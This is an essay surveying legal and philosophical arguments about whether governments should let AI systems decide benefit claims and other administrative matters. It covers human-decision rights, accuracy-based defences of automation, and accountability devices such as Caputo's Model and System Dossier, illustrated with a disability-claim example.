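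An argument for replacing elected politicians with a system that gets better results may also support government by AI. Some philosophers propose lottocracy, in which citizens chosen by lot make the laws, and argue that it could respond better to public opinion and govern better than elected politicians do. Slater, in *Political Decision-Making, Lottocracy, and AI*, says that an advanced AI system might do both better still. He thinks that lottocracy and AI policymaking would each leave out something important. Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise* illustrates what that might be. A computer questions a single citizen and uses his answers, with other data, to work out the result of an election that is never held. Even if the computer were always right, the voters would have a government that matched their wishes but that they had not chosen.

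One could reply that voters have little self-government left to lose. According to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, citizens already express a preference every few years and leave the day-to-day decisions to others. The article considers this habit dangerous because it prepares people to give up more. Loi and Spielkamp accept that some readers will find their principle unpersuasive if the public lacks the interest or skill to join the debates that openness makes possible. They still hold that citizens are entitled to answers from public authorities, even if they never ask for them.

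In the software example, Loi and Spielkamp are troubled by an unelected person who acts through the machine. If the government had chosen the principles and could confirm that the software followed them, much of their objection would disappear. The man with multiple sclerosis has a less secure benefit if he receives it because a chief executive has generous views about illness, since he can't vote her out if she changes her mind. That is a real loss, and it grows when a supplier's preferences affect thousands of claims. But a wrongful refusal would be harder for him to live with, so the argument is more useful for deciding how a government should obtain such systems than for justifying leaving his case to a fallible official.

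Traffic lights have directed citizens for a century without much harm to democracy. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, helps to explain why. In a democracy, people both make the law and have to obey it, and they should be able to switch between these roles. A red light is compatible with this because it gives everyone the same order, which anybody can understand, criticise or, at some risk, ignore. Günther contrasts it with the "micro-directive", a command that a system calculates for one person at one moment. In an example he takes from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, a driver with twelve years' experience gets a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m.

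Günther argues that if the state governed mainly through such commands, citizens would not know what it required of others. They could not put themselves in one another's place, and solidarity between them would break down. He thinks the use of such technology is a matter of degree and sees little reason to object to a device that stops drunk drivers from starting their cars. A benefits system that applied one public standard to everybody would be closer to the traffic light. One that set a separate threshold for each claimant might measure need more precisely, but the man could no longer compare his treatment with his neighbour's.

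### What the state owes the claimant

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, moves from citizens in general to the individual whose life a decision changes. She relies on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents. When someone receives a life sentence, or learns that nobody will pay for a treatment that could save their life, Susienka believes another person should bear the moral weight of the decision. That person has to endorse the judgement as their own and understand what it will mean for the individual's life. Someone who merely passes on a machine's conclusion does neither, even if human experts agree the conclusion is correct.

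Susienka does not think AI systems can take on this role. She argues that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings but lack self-consciousness, emotion and the human vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. Even if they could take on the role, she adds, people might be wrong to give it to an agent outside the relationships that create the duty. She also objects that a statistical system would judge her by her postcode or her parents' actions, and so would assess people like her instead of her own case. This objection applies more to older scoring systems than to a language model that reads a claimant's whole file.

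When the machine grants the claim of the man with multiple sclerosis, it is hard to see how he has been wronged. He might have liked a person to acknowledge how ill he is, but he would probably not give up the money for it. Susienka's argument is stronger if the man does not qualify and the machine correctly refuses him. He then has to rearrange his life around a decision that no one has considered or is prepared to defend to his face. A benefits office could respond by letting systems grant claims and leaving refusals to people.

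However, this does not vindicate the official who wrongly refused him. Meeting him and taking responsibility had some value, but she misjudged the illness that the meeting should have helped her understand. The money he needs to live on outweighs the respect she showed him. Many officials do not offer even that much. A caseworker who gets through two hundred files a day bears no more moral weight than a machine does. Susienka would have to agree, since she says recognition fails whenever nobody feels the weight of a decision. Her standard requires far more than a human signature, and much existing bureaucracy does not meet it.

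People may object to automated decisions partly because they want reasons, which a machine can supply. Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 participants three scenarios of public decision-making. Giving reasons made decisions seem fairer whether a human or a machine had made them, and reasons that were specific enough to the individual largely closed the gap between the two. Susienka could answer that a decision may seem fair and still deny someone recognition. But if a good explanation satisfied most claimants, it would be harder to argue that they had suffered a serious loss.

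People who apply a law to individual cases have to keep asking whether it is a good law. Susienka also fears that citizens who leave this work to machines will lose the sense that they are responsible for their society. An official who has to turn away one sick person after another may begin to doubt the rule and tell her superiors. A system could report the number of refusals, but someone would still have to find that number troubling and question the rule.

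She does not propose a complete ban. Someone from a group that courts have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge, and she would not necessarily stop them from having one. She wants the public to choose which decisions to reserve for people, and expects these decisions to include those about liberty, health and relationships.

### A decision-maker who can answer

Tasioulas argues from the rule of law, which he understands narrowly as a set of formal requirements, such as clear public rules and officials who follow them. He chose this value because machines, which do not get tired or take bribes, ought to be good at meeting its requirements. He writes about replacing appeal judges, but much of what he says applies to a benefits office. He borrows a comparison between two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. One treats slaves by trial and error and explains nothing. The other treats free citizens,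 discusses the illness with them and prescribes nothing without their consent. Tasioulas thinks a machine-learning system resembles the slaves' doctor, even when its decision is right.

Tasioulas holds that a person subject to a legal decision should get an explanation that they can understand, that justifies the decision in law, and that gives the actual reason for the result. One system trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the picture. A benefits system might likewise grant a valid claim because of the claimant's postcode and then produce a flawless legal justification, which Tasioulas would call "fool's gold".

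Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this serves fairness and people's ability to contest decisions better than transparency does. For the man with multiple sclerosis, they seem mostly right. If he wants to contest a refusal, he needs to know whether the stated reasons hold, and knowing how the machine works may not help him. But a system that reached the right decision in his case because of his postcode will probably get someone else's wrong, and the sound reasons in his letter would hide the fault.

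Even a perfect explanation would not fully satisfy Tasioulas. A human judge can commit herself to the law and to a particular ruling, and the losing party can hold her answerable for it. He believes people value this even when they disagree with the ruling. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami has said that the offenders she works with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even though they know the human might make more errors. Dhami would choose the algorithm. Her remark about offenders is weak evidence, since it is one researcher's impression and offenders may hope that a person will go easy on them.

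Defenders of automation can reply that a person chose to deploy the system and is answerable for that choice. Tasioulas agrees, but he distinguishes this general responsibility towards everyone the system affects from the more personal responsibility of someone who decides one case and stands behind the decision. He also values the exchange in a hearing, where a citizen argues about what the law requires and the judge has to show that she has considered the argument. The official who met the man with multiple sclerosis might have avoided her mistake if she had asked him about his bad days, so a fair hearing can make a decision more accurate as well as show respect.

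Human judges can be opaque too, and they sometimes invent their reasons afterwards. Tasioulas responds that with a human judge, genuine explanation and answerability are at least possible, and that this hope has value in itself. That is probably his weakest reply, because the mere possibility of proper treatment does not help a man who has lost his income. Tasioulas accepts that explanation and answerability may count for little or nothing if decisions are systematically wrong. A single mistaken refusal would not have that effect, but an office that wrongly refused a third of its claimants could hardly defend itself by saying that its staff were answerable.

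### A constitutional right to a person

In *Das Recht auf menschliche Entscheidung* ("The Right to a Human Decision"), the German lawyer Dorothea Mund (2022) derives such a right from Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. She relies on the principle that authorities must act according to statute, and on their duties to investigate the facts and let the person concerned take part in a fair procedure. She sees these rules as grounded in humanity, which she considers one of the original aims of the modern state.

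Mund argues in part that information systems do not interpret statutes as lawyers do and cannot exercise discretion. She finished writing in 2020, and language models that reason about legal texts have since made this argument less convincing. Her point about taking part in the procedure is less affected, because a claimant may want a person to listen to him even if a machine could have worked out the answer from his file.

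Mund thinks the right allows some decisions to be made without any human involvement, and she welcomes automation in principle because it can make administration more efficient and treat people more equally. She thinks access to a court afterwards would satisfy the right in only a few cases. Usually it requires an official to make the decision, or at least a person to review the automated one when the procedure selects it for review or the individual asks.

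Of these proposals, review on request deals best with the disability claim. If the machine correctly grants the benefit, the man has no reason to ask for a person. If it refuses, he can insist that somebody listen to him. The value of this right then depends on what the reviewer does. The usual "human in the loop" rule requires a person to review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. In *Beyond the Human in the Loop*, Perl considers this rule inadequate to protect fundamental rights and proposes an adapted form of due process instead.

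A reviewer can also introduce errors. If the machine is more accurate than she is, some of the decisions she changes will have been correct, and other claimants or taxpayers will be worse off. Giving people a hearing may justify that harm, but the American legal scholar Aziz Huq has suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve them better.

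## The view that a more accurate machine may decide

The idea that people need accurate machines more than human decision-makers comes from Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), and several other American lawyers hold similar views. Officials refuse benefits to people who qualify, grant them to people who do not, and decide similar claims differently from one another. If a system makes fewer of these mistakes, keeping an official in charge deprives some people of money or liberty that the law entitles them to. These lawyers want governments to compare each system with the officials they actually have and let the better one decide, and they do not claim that this will always be the machine.

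### How badly people decide

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, base their case for automation on human error. They begin with famous failures such as the Challenger disaster and the Bay of Pigs, though they don't claim that AI would have prevented them. Routine decisions are better evidence, because many officials apply the same rules to similar files. Coglianese and Lai cite a 2011 study by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, of the administrative judges who decide claims for American disability benefits. Among the fifteen most active judges in one office, the share of claims granted ranged from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. The figures are old and cover only that office. Some judges may have had weaker claims to decide, but the caseloads would have to differ enormously to explain such a wide gap.

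Governments usually respond to unreliable officials by adding more officials, such as a second reviewer or a panel. According to Coglianese and Lai, research generally finds that groups exaggerate biases their members share. Machines have done better in some studies. One estimated that an algorithm making bail decisions could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 percent without increasing crime. Another estimated that an algorithm choosing which factories to inspect for water pollution could find up to 600 percent more violators. Both figures are projections, not results from a working system. They also concern predictions that someone can check later, such as whether a released defendant commits a crime.

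With a single national system, the outcome of a claim would no longer depend on which judge heard it, and developers could correct the system more easily than a government could retrain thousands of officials. But a consistent system could still be inaccurate. When one judge grants 10 percent of claims and another grants 90 percent, at least one of them is probably wrong, though the figures do not show which. A system trained on all their past decisions might adopt a standard somewhere between the two and apply it to everyone, even though it is mistaken. Its errors would also affect far more people than a harsh judge's could, as happened with Australia's wrongful automated welfare debts.

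Defenders of automation also deny that officials are easier to understand than machines. Coglianese and Lai point out that human decisions can be a black box too, and that the law does not require officials to explain theirs completely. Engel agrees that the human brain is at least as opaque as a language model, but adds that people have had thousands of years of practice in dealing with one another. Machines are easier to test, however. An auditor can give a system the same disability claim a thousand times, changing only the claimant's postcode, and see whether the decision changes. The same test would not work on an official, who would quickly notice the repetition.

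### What American law allows

Coglianese and Lehr's *Regulating by Robot* (2017) is the fullest legal defence of automated government in the United States. It concludes that existing law can accommodate both automated decisions about individuals and automated making of general rules.

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may delegate some of it to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. Courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr argue that machine learning would pass this test easily, because an algorithm cannot work until someone gives it a precise mathematical goal.

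Courts are stricter when Congress hands power to private parties. Coglianese and Lehr argue that this concern does not carry over to algorithms, even though a machine may seem further removed from government than a company is. Judges object to private parties because they have interests of their own, they say, while an algorithm is designed to meet whatever goal officials set, and officials can reject its results or switch it off. They compare it to a measuring instrument. A federal court once let the communications regulator base radio ownership rules on audience figures from Arbitron, a private company, because the regulator still decided what the public interest required.

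This comparison suits the systems of 2017 better than today's language models, which take instructions in ordinary words and have values from their training. In a follow-up to the trolley experiment, Engel and his colleagues told the four models which moral theory to apply. Gemini largely followed the instruction, Mistral followed it to some extent, and Llama hardly changed its answers. It was difficult to get Claude to accept utilitarian grounds for a decision, meaning the best total outcome. An official who states a goal therefore cannot assume that the model will pursue it. Courts that accept "the public interest" as guidance might still approve the delegation, but automation would not necessarily make the delegation more precise.

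Coglianese and Lehr imagine an agency that makes rules by simulating how people would respond to various options and letting an algorithm pick the one that best achieves a set goal. Officials would still have to specify the possible rules and their consequences. They think this could work where the agency understands the process well. Researchers have used a similar method to model how a hospital should move infectious patients around. The method would be much harder to use for complex financial products, because the regulator might know too little to build a realistic simulation.

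Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, may not require a person who listens, because courts apply it as a balancing test. The test comes from the leading case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had stopped a man's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. Courts weigh what the individual stands to lose, the risk of error, and the cost to the government of a more careful procedure. A system that is cheaper and more accurate than officials does well on this test. Coglianese and Lai suggest that due process might one day require agencies to use algorithms. They would still let affected people question the main design choices, for instance through public hearings or comments.

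Not all American courts have gone in this direction. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider an algorithm's risk score when sentencing an offender, but only because the score was not the determining factor. Huq reads the ruling as requiring a human judge.

The constitutional guarantee of equal protection mainly prohibits intentional discrimination. Coglianese and Lai expect most automated systems to survive a challenge because agencies will give them neutral goals, such as predicting who qualifies for a benefit. A claimant would have to show that the decision really relied on race, and the system's opacity would make this hard to prove. Coglianese and Lai acknowledge that algorithms can reproduce bias in past decisions and can use other information as a proxy for race. A system might therefore be lawful partly because nobody can show what it did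 wrong, which is a poor reason to trust it. Their comparison with officials is more persuasive, since a minority group might still fare better under an imperfect algorithm than it does now.

American transparency law is similarly undemanding. Agencies must give reasons for their decisions and disclose information about how they work, with exceptions for things like trade secrets and law-enforcement strategies. Coglianese and Lehr (2018) think in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that an agency can meet these duties by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Courts would plausibly agree, since they already defer to agencies on complicated technical matters. But the man with multiple sclerosis would learn from such an explanation only why the agency trusts its system, not why the system refused him. The explanation would not meet the requirements of France's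 Constitutional Council.

### When to automate

Coglianese and Lai do not think an agency should automate a decision merely because the law allows it. The agency needs enough money, expertise and computing power to build the system and keep checking it. It has to define its goal precisely, including any trade-offs, such as how much accuracy it would give up for more equal results between racial groups. It also needs plenty of data that resemble the cases the system will decide, since a model that forecasts employment well in ordinary years may fail in a pandemic.

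Coglianese and Lai doubt that machine learning can settle one-off questions, such as whether a defendant drove a red Corvette through a particular junction on July 23. Language models have weakened this objection, because they can assess the evidence in one case without a large collection of similar ones. But an agency would still need such a collection to find out how often the model answers correctly.

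If these conditions hold, the agency should ask whether automation would improve on current practice for the agency, the people it serves and society. The system does not have to be perfect. A chatbot with obvious faults may still be better than hours on hold. The Postal Service could reasonably accept a few more sorting errors in return for large savings, but a regulator looking for safety risks on oil rigs could not. Coglianese and Lai also expect more public controversy when the stakes are high and officials have little chance to overrule the machine.

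An agency could meet every condition and still treat people coldly. In a summary of their argument, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) urged governments to keep opportunities for officials to engage empathically with the public. Coglianese has since conceded that the *Mathews* test almost ignores listening and concern, and proposed that courts consider a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. Under his proposal, machines would do the paperwork, and officials would have more time for the people affected.

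This proposal would keep the machine's accuracy and restore some of the contact that people lose. It would not satisfy Susienka, who wants the person facing the claimant to have made the decision and to stand behind it. It might also disappoint claimants, because an official who can sympathise with a sick man but cannot reopen his case may only frustrate him more.

### The right to a good machine

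Huq begins with two stories that support opposite conclusions. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement in 2018 and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

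A right to a human decision would have helped Taylor but not the families in Flint whose pipes were not found. Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right. People might be more accurate than machines overall. Individuals might need to take part and offer their reasons. Machines might fail to treat each case individually or to give reasoned judgements. Automated decisions might harm society more widely, for example by changing who holds power. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right.

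He also doubts that human and machine decisions are as distinct as the proposed right assumes. People design the system, so every automated decision already contains human choices. He thinks claimants really want a person to be involved when their own case is decided. The people who designed the system had never heard of Catherine Taylor, so this more modest demand still has a point.

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. In statistics, a forecast is well calibrated if the events it rates as 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* explains that the right entitles people to a good instrument, not to a correct decision in every case. Review should therefore examine the tool's overall performance, because individual appeals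 can increase the total number of errors. This can happen if mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's low grades and human reviewers wrongly raise some of them.

This right would help the man with multiple sclerosis if the system regularly misjudged illnesses that come and go. He could use the refusal he received to expose the fault, and fixing it would help other patients. But if the system rarely made mistakes and his case was one of them, the right would not get him his money. He would also struggle to prove a general fault from one letter, so someone with access to the system's records would have to look for it. Huq is right that reviewing single cases is a poor way to improve a system, but the man still needs his own case corrected.

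Coglianese's position is close to Huq's. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes Huq's proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Taken literally, this right would require the state to replace its officials with machines in some cases and forbid it from doing so in others.

### Do good results make a decision legitimate?

The public might not accept a machine even if people have a right to better decisions. The view would be stronger if people cared mainly about results, and the tax experiment in *Outcomes or participation* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023) offers some evidence that they do. The 98 participants, mostly students in Trento, Italy, could each earn 100 units of experimental money, worth about €6. The researchers told them that nobody would check whether they paid the 30-unit tax.

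Almost everyone was happy to fund the Red Cross or the local hospital, and few wanted to fund the army or the tax authority. By default, a lottery chose a single recipient from the list. Participants could bid to replace it with one of three voting rules and also stated how much tax they would pay under each arrangement:

| How the recipients were chosen | Average tax paid, out of 30 units |
|---|---|
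| Lottery | 4.3 |
| The most popular body received everything | 8.2 |
| The three most popular bodies shared the money | 10.9 |
| Every body received a share in proportion to its support | 11.5 |

On average, participants bid between four and five units to escape the lottery. Approval of the bodies they expected to be popular explained almost all of this willingness to pay, so Engel and colleagues attribute the wish for a say mainly to the wish for acceptable results.

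They also reported that having a say raised tax payments independently of the results people expected. Their main evidence was that the differences between the four arrangements stayed the same after they adjusted for those expectations. But every participant had stated a tax for all four arrangements, so adjusting for a fixed trait of each participant could hardly have changed the average differences. In a more informative test, the voting rules had much the same effect on people who approved of few recipients as on people who approved of many, although 98 participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

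A larger problem with applying the experiment to AI is that the alternative to voting was a lottery, not a competent decision-maker acting on the participants' behalf. Participants preferred some influence to pure chance, but this does not show whether they would give up that influence for a reliable machine.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* (a field study of participatory budgeting) found that giving people a say in public spending lastingly improved their view of the government's legitimacy but had no overall effect on whether they paid tax. Tax compliance rose among supporters of the governing party and fell among other participants. Good results may not earn a government much credit, because, as Engel notes, the public may not notice them and most solutions favour one group over another.

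People also judge how the state treats them, and a machine can make up much of its disadvantage here. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed a representative sample of Germans letters refusing three requests: an asylum seeker's to move nearer to his sister, a mother's for a bilingual nursery place, and a graduate's to study for a master's in psychology. Some letters came from an official and others from an automated system, and their reasons ranged from none to a specific explanation, such as that the chosen nurseries were full. Participants rated the fairness of each decision on a seven-point scale.

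Without reasons specific to the case, the official scored about half a point higher than the machine. The gap shrank to 0.17 points when the letter explained what had led to the refusal, and to 0.21 when it explained what would have changed the result. The gap practically disappeared for the university application but remained noticeable for the nursery place. Henning and Langenbach's estimates also imply that a machine that gave specific reasons scored higher than an official who only referred to "applicable regulations".

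Letters that stated only the general rule left most of the gap. The general explanations that American courts would probably accept may therefore do little to persuade people. Participants were also judging hypothetical cases in which other people were refused, and the researchers had written the reasons. A real system might produce equally convincing reasons for a wrong decision, and the people who received them might find the decision just as fair.

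### Decisions without a right answer

A decision can be accurate only if there is a correct answer. There usually is one when an inspector predicts which factory is polluting a river. It is less clear that there is one for a disability claim, because reasonable people disagree about who is too ill to work. When a city decides whether to spend money on a library or a bus route, there may be no correct answer.

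The view's defenders accept much of this. Huq would not use machines where there is no good measure of what they are supposed to predict, as with some kinds of job performance, or where the decision requires a moral judgement. Coglianese and Lai say that an algorithm cannot pursue a vague goal such as fairness until someone defines it. These limits rule out machine decisions in much of what governments do, including many of the discretionary decisions that German law reserves for officials.

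In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that the failings of human decision-makers do not show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations. This is a strong objection to a system that reduces a person to a risk score. Language models can discuss such considerations, but different models answer the trolley dilemmas differently, and no accuracy test can show which of them has the right values.

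An AI system might instead try to work out what citizens want and treat that as the right answer. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, reject this as a basis for binding decisions. They argue that the public has no single will to discover, because what people appear to want depends partly on how they are asked and how their answers are combined. They would use AI summaries of public opinion to help citizens understand one another, but leave the decision to a political process.

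Even routine claims involve this kind of choice. An agency that automates disability benefits has to decide how many unfounded claims it will pay to avoid refusing one person who is too ill to work. A machine can apply any ratio it is given, probably more consistently than fifteen judges would. But nobody can determine the right ratio from past claims, so someone has to choose it before the system decides its first case.

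## The view that people should control the system, not each decision

Whoever chooses that ratio shapes thousands of decisions without making any of them. Some lawyers and political scientists would organise human control of the state in much the same way. People would set a system's aims, approve it before use, audit it and withdraw it if it failed, while the system handled many individual cases without an official.

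Supporters of this middle position agree with Dorfman and Harel that public power must stay with people, but they share Coglianese and Lai's doubt that having an official sign off on every decision does much to keep it there. France's Constitutional Council came close to this position in its 2018 decision on algorithms.

One argument for this position is that requiring officials to oversee each decision puts the blame on the wrong people. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people are generally bad at catching an algorithm's mistakes, and that rules requiring them to do so shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to frontline staff with little power over it. If a system is safe only when officials keep overruling it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm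 publicly and win democratic approval before they adopt it. He is more sceptical of government algorithms than most people who hold the middle position, and would ban police use of facial recognition.

### Why capable government is hard to follow

Caputo gives the most detailed version of this position, writing about American federal agencies. He traces his capability-accountability trap to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways. Judges could not evaluate the economics behind the commission's freight rates, and voters could not remove the commissioners. By 1913 the Supreme Court had settled on a compromise: judges would leave the substance of a decision to the commission and check whether it had enough evidence and had followed a fair procedure.

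Caputo finds the same remedies after each later wave of technology. Lawmakers and courts clarified who held which powers and made agencies keep a record, give reasons and disclose information. He counts three such settlements, for the railways, the New Deal and the computerised environmental science of the *Chevron* years. Each made particular decisions easier to review. But the procedures accumulated, and agencies began to write for the judges who might review their files. Caputo calls the resulting delay, cost and defensive paperwork a "scrutability tax".

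Scrutability is his term for how well courts, parliament and the public can understand a decision and see who is responsible for it. He thinks a lack of scrutability explains the trap. Capable agencies are hard to hold to account because their work is hard to follow, so a state that made complex work easier to understand could have both capability and accountability. One part of scrutability can improve without the other. *Trump v. Slaughter* made it clearer who answers for an agency, but it did not make an emissions model easier to understand.

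Language models can do some of people's reading for them, while earlier technologies gave them more to read. Caputo imagines congressional staff asking a system which assumptions most affect an agency's cost estimate and how the estimate would change under different ones. An agency could use a model to sort hundreds of thousands of public comments by objection and answer each objection once. A claimant could get a letter explaining what evidence was missing, instead of a standard form.

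The same tools could mislead people. An agency that explains its own proposal through a chatbot it runs can play down the drawbacks, so Caputo would have an independent body check samples of the answers. Even if an AI system's summary of a decision is good, a judge who relies only on that summary has to trust a second system, which she may be no better able to check than the first.

### Three types of decision

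Caputo would give AI the largest role in mass adjudication, where agencies apply fairly definite criteria to huge numbers of benefit claims, licences and permits. AI systems could match facts to criteria, flag unusual cases and explain refusals. He mostly describes them as aids to human adjudicators, but also suggests concentrating the work in one or a few systems. Like Coglianese and Lai, he thinks a system is easier to correct than thousands of officials, since a court order to fix an algorithm improves every later case. This is probably the best argument for controlling the system instead of each decision.

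In technical rulemaking, such as setting air-quality standards or approving drugs, AI could model the effects of different options, summarise studies and put the findings in plain language. Experts would still make the judgement, and AI would not remove the scientific uncertainty.

Caputo does not want AI to make contested value choices, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions. AI could show who gains and who loses from each option. But Caputo worries about "values laundering", in which an agency hides a political choice behind a machine's apparent neutrality.

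These types overlap more than Caputo's scheme suggests. He treats disability claims as mass adjudication, yet the wide gap in approval rates between American judges suggests that the criteria leave them a good deal of discretion. Setting the ratio of unfounded payments to wrongful refusals also requires a value judgment. Caputo partly deals with this by requiring agencies to put such settings on the record and explain how they chose them. But elected politicians could hardly debate every setting in every system, so somebody would have to decide which ones they should debate.

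### Three legal devices

Caputo's first device is the Model and System Dossier, a file that an agency would have to compile for any AI system it relies on in adjudication or rulemaking. It would describe the system's task and data, its test results for different groups and types of case, and attempts to make it fail. It would also include a monitoring plan, a log of changes, the officials responsible, and any limits the supplier places on disclosure. A system that recommends refusing benefits would need a much fuller dossier than one that sorts the post.

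The agency must also state whether a person reviews every output, only flagged ones or none, so the Dossier does not itself require an official to review each case. It would form part of the administrative record, the file a court examines, so people could challenge a decision by pointing to gaps in the Dossier.

The second device deals with updates. A new version of a model can change who receives a benefit as much as a new regulation would, without anyone outside the agency noticing. Caputo would require the agency to update the Dossier, give notice and explain what it expects to happen whenever a change is material. Signs of a material change include a shift in approval rates, in the factors that drive the results or in the effects on particular groups, or a move to a different kind of model. Minor adjustments would need only an entry in the log.

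Caputo is less clear about how much procedure a material change requires. He says his rule would demand less than full public notice and comment. But the Supreme Court has barred judges from imposing procedures that the statute does not contain. Caputo answers that a material change in effect amends the agency's rule, so the existing process for amending rules applies. That process is often full notice and comment. Congress could resolve the problem by writing a lighter procedure into law.

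The third device, deference to audit, is for judges who cannot evaluate a system themselves. If the agency has kept its Dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent confirmation that it met the standards, the court presumes that the technical side of the decision is reasonable. A claimant can overcome the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general. Caputo would divide the auditing between units inside agencies, outside bodies such as Congress's audit office and the inspectors general, and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact.

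### One model replaces another

To see how the devices would work together, suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year with a model that gets 92 percent right, then replaces it with one that gets 95 percent right. One claimant in ten has an illness that comes and goes, such as multiple sclerosis, and the new model is worse than the old one at judging these claims.

| Claimants | Claims a year | Errors, old model | Errors, new model |
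|---|---|---|---|
| Illness that comes and goes | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 |

The agency makes 3,000 fewer mistakes a year, but people with these illnesses are now twice as likely to get a wrong decision.

This should show up in the Dossier, which has to report results for different kinds of case, but only if somebody thinks to test this group separately and the test is large enough. A sample of 200 files would contain about 20 from the group, and an increase from two errors to four could easily be chance. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 200, and an increase from 20 errors to 40 would be hard to dismiss as chance.

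Under the second device, the change is material because it harms one group, even though the overall figure has improved. The agency has to announce and explain the change, which gives patients' organisations a chance to object. Caputo's rule does not require the agency to keep the old model, but the notice might prompt someone to suggest using the old model for the 10,000 claims it handles better and the new one for the rest. If the agency can identify the group from its files, total errors would then fall to 4,000, fewer than with either model alone.

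Suppose the agency uses the new model for everyone, and a man with multiple sclerosis sues after it wrongly refuses his claim. If an independent auditor has confirmed the test results, the court presumes that they are sound. The man can accept them and still use the 20 percent error rate for people like him as evidence against the agency. The dispute is then whether the agency may make 1,000 more errors in his group in return for 4,000 fewer among everyone else. An audit can't settle that value choice, so judges should not extend the presumption to it. If the agency never tested his group, he can challenge the gap in the Dossier, but only if he or his lawyer suspects a pattern.

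Caputo warns against setting aside every decision a flawed system has made, because that could leave huge numbers of people waiting even though the flaw never affected them. A court could instead order the agency to reconsider the refusals in the man's group. Unlike Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine, such an order would also make the agency reconsider the man's own claim.

### Keeping a person answerable

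The agency might write to the man that the new model had made a mistake, which would leave him with nobody to blame but a machine. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call this an "ethics sink", a gap in responsibility that people overlook because they wrongly treat something, such as an AI system, as able to bear the responsibility.

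Schmitz and Bryson argue that an AI system cannot bear responsibility, whether or not it is conscious. As Weber observed, officials obey partly because they have something to lose. A developer can build a system that responds to penalties, but can remove that response just as easily. Switching off a faulty model protects the public but holds no one to account. Schmitz and Bryson compare AI to the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of an organisation, which give it strength but do not set its direction.

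Schmitz and Bryson propose a three-step framework that requires the state to keep clear and just lines of accountability that end with people. For these lines to be just, whoever takes the blame must have had room to decide. In the invented example, that would be the official who approved the replacement, not the caseworker who posted the letters. Schmitz and Bryson think ethics sinks result from how institutions design their systems and procedures, so an agency cannot excuse one as an unavoidable effect of AI.

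People must also be able to verify that a system works correctly in its setting, though they need not understand its inner workings. If a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, a reader can check the documents to see whether it is right. Schmitz and Bryson think such checks will always be possible as long as legislation and its results remain readable to people. That seems too confident. Comparing two documents is easy, but an official checking whether a man is too ill to work may have to repeat the whole assessment, and she may do it less well than the system did.

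Finally, they say the state should introduce AI only where it undermines neither the faithful execution of the law nor stewardship, which means keeping the state stable and able to serve the public in the long run. They disagree with Caputo on this, at least in emphasis. Following the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they argue that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes expose wrongdoing. Caputo's plan to concentrate adjudication in a few systems would remove much of this variety.

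Variation among human decision-makers can leave a claimant with a judge who refuses nine cases out of ten, but it also gives some protection against a rarer and much more serious danger. If a new government ordered the agency to reject as many claims as it could get away with, an AI system could apply the order from the next morning, while some of a thousand officials would object, delay or talk to a journalist. An agency could keep enough experienced officials to notice and resist such an order, though this would reduce the savings from automation.

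### When a machine helps to design policy

Governments can also use AI to work out what their policies should be. Bello y Villarino (2023), in *A Tale of Two Automated States*, thinks administrative law needs a different approach to this use. An agency can test a system that decides benefit claims before using it, and a person can later compare any single decision with what an official would have done. But nobody can redo the work of a system that has simulated a thousand possible school reforms.

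Policy design does offer one advantage for accountability. A minister can support a reform for reasons she never states, but officials must write down the objectives, limits and preferences that a system needs to search for the best policy, so courts and the public can examine them. Bello y Villarino ranks them by source, with constitutional duties first, then the priorities of the government or ministry, and then the choices of the particular decision-maker.

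Bello y Villarino gives the example of a system for improving school results. One policy would raise the results of both rich and poor pupils by 10 percent. Another, at the same cost, would raise them by 7 percent for rich pupils and 9 percent for poor pupils. If officials have told the system to offer only policies that reduce inequality, it will never show them the first policy, even though every pupil would do better under that policy. He would let the system present it with a clear warning that it breaks the condition, so that politicians could consider it and tackle inequality in some other way.

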